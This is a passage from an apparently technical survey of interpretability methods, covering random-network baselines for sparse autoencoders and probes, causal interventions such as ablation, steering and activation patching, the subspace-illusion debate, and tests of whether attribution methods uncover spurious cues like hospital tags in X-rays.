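Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline almost certainly can't represent real features, because the chance that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That calculation is correct for an exact match, but a latent can respond to a feature and help reconstruct it without pointing exactly in its direction.

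The paper's check on the limit supports this reading. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. The team takes the small drops in probing and editing as a sign that these metrics are insensitive to what the SAE learns. But a direction held at 0.95 can still reach a cosine of 0.31 with any direction perpendicular to its starting one, which is 15 times the typical chance value. A better comparison is the completely frozen version, which started from the same kind of random directions and had an explained variance of 0.430 and an editing score of 0.562. Letting training determine a tenth of each direction's squared length thus produced most of the improvement in both. Probing did not improve (the frozen version scored 0.669), which makes sense if it depends mainly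 on the encoder.

Small movements also matter in ordinary SAEs. The team found that one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, against a final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved. The team calls this lazy training and suggests that SAEs may mostly learn to choose well from a large random dictionary, which would explain why so many different dictionaries reconstruct about equally well. However, a dictionary that is 80% random by cosine still contains learned content, so the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder are much cleaner tests of whether a score depends on learning.

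Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines on the same data, evaluate them on the same metrics with several seeds, and report the gap on each. That seems sensible. A new SAE that beat all three baselines by a wide margin on one metric would be more convincing than one that slightly improved on older SAEs across ten metrics.

### A significance test with random networks

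A comparison with one random network leaves open how much random networks differ from each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher makes B random networks, applies the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the real network as part of the group. If it were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). Without the added 1, a real network that ranked first would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

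The experiments used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A result was significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beat all 20. If one random network tied with it, p rose to 2/21, or about 0.095.

The sentiment experiment trained linear probes on each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Each probe's input is the average of a sentence's token activations, which depends on the words in the sentence even in a random network, so a probe can learn that the vectors for "terrible" and "boring" go with bad reviews. To improve on that, BERT would have to help with sentences where counting words isn't enough, such as those with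 negation or sarcasm. Its advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers, so a larger or harder test set might well have shown a significant difference.

The part-of-speech experiment predicted the tag of every token in 500 sentences. The trained network's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, but that margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. Training could plausibly help more with this task than with sentiment, because many words change their part of speech with context.

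The result for the middle layers is still weaker than it looks, because the test ran on all 12 of BERT's layers. At the 5% level, passing a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 random networks, and p-values of 0.048 pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only if all 12 layers have p-values that low. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes less computation. This is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough, but it can only show that some layer is better.

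The third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations, using 20 random networks that kept the trained embeddings for comparison. An early version of the paper gave the share of variance explained at the embeddings as 0.12 but said that random layers reduced it to 0.38, which is a higher number. The corrected figure for the embeddings is 0.45.

By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the average of the random ones. The p-value is still 0.048 because it depends only on rank and the number of networks, so it should always appear with the effect size. But random networks with the same embeddings give very similar results, so their standard deviation is tiny and even a modest gain amounts to many standard deviations. The gain in variance explained is therefore more useful than the number of standard deviations.

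Testing a probe against 20 random networks takes little compute, since each network needs only a pass over the data and a new linear fit. SAEs take much longer to test, because each null dictionary has to be trained. Each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so 20 null dictionaries for one layer would take about ten days of GPU time. Most researchers will have to use fewer, and they can then report the range of null scores without a p-value.

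### Choosing the null model

These nulls are not interchangeable, because each destroys something different:

| Null model | What it leaves intact | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels for the probe | The network and its activations | Could the probe have fitted chance? |
| Network retrained on shuffled labels | The inputs and the architecture | Does the explanation depend on how inputs relate to labels? |
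| All weights random | The inputs and the architecture | Does the result need any training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The embeddings as well | Did the layers add anything? |
| One random layer | All the other layers | Does the result depend on what this layer learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and linear information | Are individual neurons special? |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network learned early | When in training did the feature appear? |
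| Frozen dictionary | The network and the rest of the SAE | Does the score need learned latents? |

In the sentiment experiment, the probes on BERT failed the comparison with a randomly weighted network, though they would easily have passed a test with shuffled labels because they did far better than guessing on the trained layers. Sentiment can be decoded from BERT's activations, but the experiment gives no good evidence that BERT's training made this possible.

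A null that is easy to beat makes a finding look stronger. In the geography experiment, randomising the embeddings too would presumably have removed most of the 0.45, which came from training, and made the full network look far more impressive. To test a claim about what the layers compute, the researcher has to keep the trained embeddings in the control.

A null can also be impossible to beat. Suppose a researcher rotates all the activations by a random orthogonal matrix R. A linear probe with weights w gives the score w·h on an activation h. After the rotation, a probe with weights Rw gives the same score, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. Rw also has the same length as w, so a penalty on that length makes no difference. The probe will therefore always tie with this null, whatever the network has learned. Rotation is still a good test for a claim about a single neuron, because it mixes that neuron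 with all the others.

The comparison also depends on how the weights are randomized. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, networks whose weights were random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at step 0 did, especially in how strongly the latents fired in larger models. They suspect that training changes the scale of the weights considerably. A difference between the trained model and the model at step 0 could therefore reflect scale alone, so noise with a matching scale is the stricter comparison.

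### Do random networks preserve real structure?

An obvious reply to these results is that the random network isn't empty. It still processes real text, and the features an SAE finds in it may be real features of that text. Heap and colleagues accept that this is possible, and they show how it could work. Suppose that the input x combines many rarely active features z, each with its own direction in a matrix D:

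x = Dz + noise

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The same features are active on the same inputs, and only their directions have changed, so an SAE that could find them in x may well find them in Wx. Real layers are not just matrices, but when the team tested a small random network with a nonlinearity, this kind of structure was still visible.

Other results from the same experiments complicate the reply, because they suggest that random layers may create some apparent structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues measured how sparse an SAE's latent activity can be while still reaching a given explained variance. Ordinary word vectors became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network. Gaussian noise, which has no features to find, was nearly as easy to reconstruct sparsely as the structured toy data. The team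 leaves open which effect is larger in full language models.

Where the reply is right, a latent from a random network accurately describes the network's activations, and the mistake is to attribute the latent to training. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone could use a "bank" latent to find every passage that mentions a bank, regardless of where the latent came from, but would learn almost nothing from it about how a model decides whether to approve a loan.

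### Reading a tie

A tie with the null weakens the score as evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the trained and random networks contain the same features, because very different sets of latents can have the same average. Suppose every latent in a random network responds to a single word, and their descriptions score 0.85 on average. In the trained network, half the latents respond to single words and score 0.90, while the other half respond to more abstract patterns, which are harder to describe, and score 0.80. The averages are equal, although only the trained network has abstract latents, and those latents lower its auto-interpretability score. Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models, only that the average score doesn't show whether they have.

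It is therefore better to compare individual latents on a measure that learning should affect. A researcher interested in a latent for sarcasm could check how often a random network's SAE yields a latent that passes the same tests, including tests on near misses and on texts from a new source. The search has to be equally thorough in both networks, since the best of 100,000 latents will look better than the best of 1,000.

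A probe can beat a random network without detecting the intended feature. A random network is a good comparison for features that require no learning, but a trained network has also learned the confounders that take some understanding to detect. The lie detectors that followed the prompt are an example. Recognising that an answer disobeys an instruction, or that a character is speaking, probably requires a trained language model, so a probe that tracked either one would easily beat a random network without being a lie detector.

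## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the feature

A feature can score higher in a trained network than in every random network and still have no effect on what the trained network does, because training can leave a network with information that it doesn't use.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with networks that classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification, and another set on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes to predict tense from the networks' sentence vectors, using new sentences in both tenses. For a network that averages over the words of a sentence, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after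 ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. The results for predicting whether the subject was singular or plural were similar, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both kinds of training.

One could object that a network that never sees the present tense has no chance to learn to discard tense. A test with artificial strings avoids this problem. The networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet probes detected it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less well but did no worse at the task, so networks may keep useless information partly because they have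 room for it.

Showing that a network uses a feature therefore takes an intervention.

### Ablation

Ablation removes the feature. For a direction v of length 1, the simplest version subtracts the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

This sets the component to zero, which may be an unusual value. If v·h lies between 8 and 12 on all ordinary inputs, an activation with a component of zero is unlike anything later layers have processed, and the output may change for that reason alone. Replacing the component with its average m is safer:

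h′ = h − (v·h − m)v

The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′ and compares the output with the original.

Any change to an activation can do some damage, so a fair control for ablating a feature is to subtract a random vector of the same length as the change the ablation made. Ablating a random direction is too easy a control, because an activation's component along that direction is usually tiny and removing it changes almost nothing. Directions for unrelated concepts, scaled in the same way, are a stricter control than random vectors, because networks may be insensitive to most random directions.

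The researcher should also measure outputs that the feature shouldn't affect. If removing a "French" direction makes a model worse at arithmetic and spelling as well as French, the ablation has probably damaged the model in general.

Finally, researchers should train a new probe on the ablated activations to check that the information is gone, because removing one direction often leaves the same information available along others. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties by training the network to defeat a probe (adversarial training), but did not fully succeed.

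### Steering

Steering adds more of the feature:

h′ = h + αv

To change a sparse autoencoder latent from zᵢ to zᵢ′, the researcher adds (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ to the network's activation, where dᵢ is the latent's direction. This does not change the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

A small α may do nothing even for a feature the network uses, while a very large one can disrupt the output whatever the direction. It is therefore best to test several strengths with both signs, and to compare the results with those for random vectors of the same lengths. If the output changes steadily with α for the real direction, the change reverses when α changes sign, and the random vectors have little effect, then the effect is specific to that direction.

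Steering shows only that a direction can influence the output. The network's activations may never vary along that direction in ordinary use.

### Activation patching

Patching copies an activation from another input, which avoids choosing an arbitrary intervention strength. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of that component's own. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling the location.

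To test a single direction, the researcher copies only the component along it:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

The source is the input that supplies the value, and the base is the input whose run the researcher changes. Ideally the two differ only in the feature, because the patch also carries over anything else that varies along v. As a control, the researcher can take the value from a source in which the feature is the same as in the base, and this patch should change nothing.

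Researchers often don't know which direction to patch, so they search for one with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best produces the intended change in output. Because DAS fits the direction to examples, it can over-fit them just as a probe can. Makelov and colleagues found that over-fitting was a problem when the training examples contained few names, and they tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

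### The subspace illusion

Patching activations along a direction can change the output as intended even if the network doesn't use that direction. Suppose activations are two-dimensional, with u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The label determines whether an activation is u or −u, but later layers use only the coordinate along w, which is zero for every input, so the network never uses the label.

Now patch along v = (u + w)/√2, taking the value from a source at u and inserting it into a base at −u. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2·v = u + w:

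−u + (u + w) = w

The patched activation has a coordinate of 1 along w, so the output changes. Patching in the other direction, from −u into u, gives a coordinate of −1 along w and changes the output the opposite way. This looks exactly like switching a feature that the network uses. Patching along u alone would not change the output, because no later layer uses u, and neither would patching along w alone, because both inputs have the same value along w. The combined direction correlates with the label because of u and affects the output because of w. Makelov and colleagues call u "causally disconnected" and w "dormant".

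They found such a direction in GPT-2 Small by testing the model on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off as John is handing something over. The model should name the other person, Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. An MLP, a block that processes each token separately, sits between the two groups of heads. The earlier work had found no significant role for it in this task.

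The team used DAS to find one direction for name order in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the correct name's log-odds lead over the other name. A reduction above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

| What the team patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
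| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The second row is the main test for the illusion. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. The team split the direction into a part within those dimensions and a part outside them, then patched along the outside part alone. Most of the effect disappeared. If the network really used the direction, removing the part that later layers can't read should have made no difference. In the residual stream, every direction can be read by at least one later layer, so the team treated whatever the three main name-choosing heads can't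 read as disconnected.

Patching the whole activation is a simpler test. If the MLP carried the name order, replacing its whole activation should shift the answer at least as far as replacing one direction, but it slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. The team also checked which part of the direction distinguished the two name orders and found that it was mostly the disconnected part.

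The evidence against the MLP direction is that its effect depended on its disconnected part, which no later layer reads. The size of that part isn't suspicious in itself, since its length was about 0.65, while the same part of a random direction in that space would have a length of about 0.87.

The illusion is probably common, because any MLP between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it meets both conditions. The MLP's hidden activations will usually separate the feature's values, since the MLP computes those activations from the residual stream. Some pattern of hidden activations will also write to the direction that the later component reads. The MLP doesn't need to have learned anything for the illusion to occur, and the team found an even stronger direction after replacing its weights with random ones.

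The same problem affects fact editing, which changes a layer's weights so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues found that in a range of GPT-2 XL's layers, a standard editing method does almost the same thing as an intervention along one direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction destroyed the effect. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. This agrees with an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that editing works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

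### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these directions as facts about how networks distribute information.

Their main argument is that the test for the illusion can reject a genuine direction. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, as it should. But removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation patching along that gives only 1.8.

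That result depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, which here is (0, 2, 1)/√5 and gives an output of 5. The genuine direction therefore passes, although the reply predicts in a footnote that rescaling would make its failure worse. The illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves a multiple of the same vector, so it passes too, and the test can't distinguish the two here. The test does work in the two-dimensional example above, where only w is left and patching along w does nothing.

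Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. They point out that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has mostly failed, and that a large percentage reduction in log-odds can reflect a trivial change. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds. But GPT-2 favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, so reducing the log-odds by 46.7% brings the odds to roughly 6 to 1. That effect is real and needs an explanation, even if the answer rarely changes.

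They also criticise the experiment on facts, which fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer. Fitting the direction to many facts and testing it on others would have been much more informative.

The two groups also differ over what counts as an explanation. In the two-dimensional example,

u = ½(u + w) + ½(u − w)

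Two explanations predict the same output for every ordinary input. Either the network ignores u, or it uses both u + w and u − w and their effects on the output cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but find the second explanation implausible, because the features would have to cancel almost exactly in every MLP along the way. The result with random weights supports their view, since a random MLP can't have learned to balance two features.

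The practical advice is less controversial, and both groups want directions tested on new examples. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where an earlier component can't bypass the patch, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they could control name order from the residual stream (70% of answers) but barely from the MLP (4%).

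Researchers still use DAS. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses it to look for each variable of a proposed algorithm in a small set of perpendicular directions. It scores the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

### Linking two directions that are both in use

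Searching the residual stream doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the direction that affects the output is active on ordinary inputs. Its example is an absurd grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

Suppose one coordinate of the activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Only the number coordinate affects the verb. Patch along (1, 1)/√2 from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter". The activations are (2, −1) and (−2, −1), so the patch adds (2, 2):

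(−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)

The number coordinate has changed from singular to plural, so the model will now continue with "are". The patch changed this coordinate through the difference in gender, although the network never connects gender to number.

The test for disconnected parts is unlikely to catch this, because other components may well read gender, for instance to choose between "he" and "she". *Parasite Features* reports that DAS, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found such features in real models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the network uses a feature.

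A sensible safeguard is to run the same search for a rule the network can't plausibly follow, such as one linking gender to the verb. If the search succeeds nearly as well for the absurd rule as for the proposed one, success with the proposed rule is weak evidence that the network follows it. Control tasks serve the same purpose for probes, and Arora and colleagues applied them to this kind of analysis in 2024.

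### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

The problem gets much worse if the search isn't limited to linear directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied searches that transform the activation with a reversible function φ, swap some of the transformed coordinates between inputs, and transform the result back. This is ordinary patching along directions when φ is a rotation, but a φ that is itself a neural network can use information that the model encodes in more complicated ways.

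They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if φ can be any reversible function, any network can be perfectly matched to any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, φ can then work like a lookup table. It can recover both inputs from their activations, work out the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

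Such functions can be found in practice. The team tested Pythia models on a task like the one with Mary and John, where the proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. With a flexible φ, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. The search also worked on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, though less well than on their random versions. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

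The flexible maps worked on unseen sentences when the training and test sets used the same names, but their accuracy was low when the two sets shared no names. Someone who splits the examples at random could therefore wrongly conclude that an untrained network implements the algorithm.

Restricting the search to linear maps is a reasonable response on current evidence. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. But most searches are linear, so they would rarely find a counterexample. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that linear maps occasionally scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. The random-network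 comparison is therefore as important for interventions as for probes.

### When removing a used feature changes nothing

Interventions can also miss features that the network uses, because a second path can carry the same feature. In the network that computes A OR B from two copies of its input, switching off either copy alone does not change the output.

Another form of redundancy appears only after the ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the "hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues discovered in 2023 when they ablated components that had seemed important and the model's behaviour didn't change. In some cases, later components that are normally inactive take over when an earlier one is missing. GPT-2 also has backup heads that can help choose the name in the task with Mary and John. Makelov and colleagues suspect that extra heads like these explain why their learned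 direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, compared with 111.5% for a direction they calculated from the three main heads.

Ablating components together can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A hundred candidate latents form 4,950 pairs, and the feature may be spread over more than two of them. Intervening on the residual stream after all the known paths have written to it takes less compute, although later layers may still recover the feature from other tokens.

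Adding the feature where it is absent also helps. In the A OR B network, forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, but when the input is 1 and A is forced to 0, B keeps the output at 1. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions, and a difference between the two results is a sign of redundancy.

### Separate when read, mixed when steered

A feature that appears specific to one concept when measured with a probe may still affect several concepts when someone changes it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 383,000 generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could set how strongly any two of these concepts were correlated in the data used to train sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

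The latents looked good when the team observed them without intervening. Most responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. Probes kept improving as they used more latents, up to at least ten, which is another reason ablating a single latent may change little.

For steering, the team chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept, since earlier work had found that the latents that best detect a concept often aren't the ones that control it. They set that latent to five times its highest activation in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. The selectivity score is

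selectivity = |effect on the intended concept| / sum of |effects on the other concepts|

Different values of the same concept don't count as other concepts, because making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, autoencoder and correlation, and 0.62 in the twelfth. The scores were low even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data, so confounded data isn't the main cause of the side effects.

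A score of 0.30 means that the side effects, summed over several other concept values, are more than three times the intended effect. If there were eight such values, each side effect would average only about 40% of the intended effect, and a latent that affected every value equally would score 0.125. The latents were therefore partly selective, and a few were very selective. Setting a latent to five times its maximum takes the activation well outside its normal range, which may have made the side effects larger than they would be in ordinary use.

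The team also steered two latents at once and found that the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They interpret this as evidence that the latents act on separate subspaces, even though both affect the same concepts. But if everything between the latents and the final probe were linear, the effects of any two directions would add up, even if the directions were nearly identical. The result is useful for predicting the effect of steering with several latents, but it is weaker evidence that their subspaces are separate.

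The main finding doesn't depend on that interpretation. A latent's clean firing pattern doesn't show that using it to make a model's answers more positive will leave their tense and subject area unchanged, so both have to be measured. Good results on one editing benchmark aren't enough either, since dictionaries with partly random directions can also achieve them.

### What a result licenses

If steering with a direction changes the output and random vectors of the same size don't, the researcher can say that the direction controls the output at that strength. That is enough for someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour. Showing that the network itself uses the direction requires ablation or patching that keeps activations within their ordinary range and has an effect that holds on inputs with new names and wording. For patching, the effect should also survive removing any disconnected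 part of the direction, and the same search should fail on random networks and absurd rules.

Intervention can show that the network uses a direction, but not what the direction represents. If a direction labeled "lying" actually tracks disobeying an instruction, and the model uses that information, ablating the direction will change the output even though the label is wrong. Researchers still need examples where lying and disobedience occur separately to identify what the direction tracks.

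If an ablation changes nothing, the network didn't need that direction at that layer for those inputs. The result is stronger if a new probe can no longer find the information after the ablation, joint ablations and patches in both directions also change nothing, and the same procedure has a clear effect on a feature the network is known to use. An ablation that changes none of 100 answers could still change up to about 3.6% of answers in general, at 95% confidence. It might also shift the probabilities too little to change any answers.

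## Finding spurious cues that the network has in fact learned

Most of the errors so far came from the researcher's method. But sometimes the network has learned to rely on a spurious cue, like the hospital marker in the pneumonia example, and a good method should report it. Many people use interpretability methods to find such cues, so it matters whether the methods can find one that nobody suspects.

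### The watermark and the hospital

The best-known case comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The team made attribution maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output among the pixels. On some pictures, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the tags for years.

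The team confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had a different flaw, which the team missed when inspecting the maps by eye but found when a program grouped each class's maps by similarity. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the maps highlighted the padding added at the edges to make each picture square. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes, and changing how it was made strongly affected the network's output.

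Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a medical shortcut mainly by testing at another hospital. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new X-rays from both places together, the AUROC was 0.931, but it was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because, in about 73% of the pairs used to calculate it, the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, and the team trained another network that identified the hospital correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gives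 an AUROC of 0.861.

On X-rays from Indiana, the AUROC fell to 0.815, though this figure is imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Better evidence comes from training sets in which the team controlled how common pneumonia was at each of the two training hospitals. When the rate was the same at both, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one of them, the network did better on images from the training hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

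Testing a network on data from a new hospital can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, but finding the cues they had been using required further analysis.

### Planted cues that the analyst does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted spurious cues in images to test whether explanations can identify them. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled for arthritis, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, and each appeared in only one class.

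The team then checked that the networks relied on the cues. It added the cue to images that a network had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how often the answer changed to that class. It called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

Four of the methods were attribution maps: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. The team compared maps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. These are the results for the tag on the hand X-rays, where the "ideal map" highlights only the tag:

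| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious network with normal network, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag fairly well when the image contains it. But an analyst who suspects nothing may look only at untagged images. The second row simulates this, and the team takes high similarity between the two networks' maps to mean that the analyst would notice nothing. The paper counts values below 0.4 as weak similarity, so three of the methods gave different maps for the two networks. This difference wouldn't help an analyst who has only the spurious network, and two normal networks might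 also give different maps.

The third row is the most worrying because the maps highlighted the tag even though these networks ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

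TCAV, the concept score, raised fewer false alarms. When the analyst tested for each cue, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the analyst tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of spurious and normal networks didn't differ significantly. The team also tried influence functions, which rank training images by how much they affected the network's answer on a test image. For a spurious network, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, but only when the test image contained it too.

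Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told one group about possible spurious cues and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Spurious network, uninformed | Spurious network, informed |
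|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helps people find a cue they don't suspect. However, uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious network one point below the normal one, while those without an explanation rated the two the same. These explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

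*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation. The score ranks methods by how well they separate networks that have learned spurious cues from normal ones. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a method would help an analyst who has one network and no normal copy to compare it with.

Newer methods generate a list of candidate cues, so the analyst doesn't have to think of them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes one that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. The classifiers learned four of the five planted cues. The method clearly identified three, described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. These results are much better than those for attribution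 maps, but five cues are too few to estimate how often the method would miss one.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens candidate cues using examples where the cue and the label disagree. Suppose the word "refund" usually appears in complaints. Among reviews that are not complaints, the screen compares how often the classifier predicts "complaint" when the word is present and when it is absent. If the rate is significantly higher with the word, the cue gets a second test with counterfactual examples. The second test is necessary because reviews that mention refunds without being complaints may still resemble complaints in other ways. The screen uses training examples, so it could miss the cue if the classifier has memorised their labels.

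### Forcing the network to use a known cue

A network that relies on a planted tag may also use real medical signs, in which case a map that highlights only the tag would leave out part of what the network uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by making everything except the cue useless. They relabelled photographs of birds as one of two classes, at random with equal probability, then altered part of every photograph in one class. The alteration was a watermark, a blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most 50%, so if a classifier is more than 95% accurate, a correct map should put almost all of its weight on the altered region.

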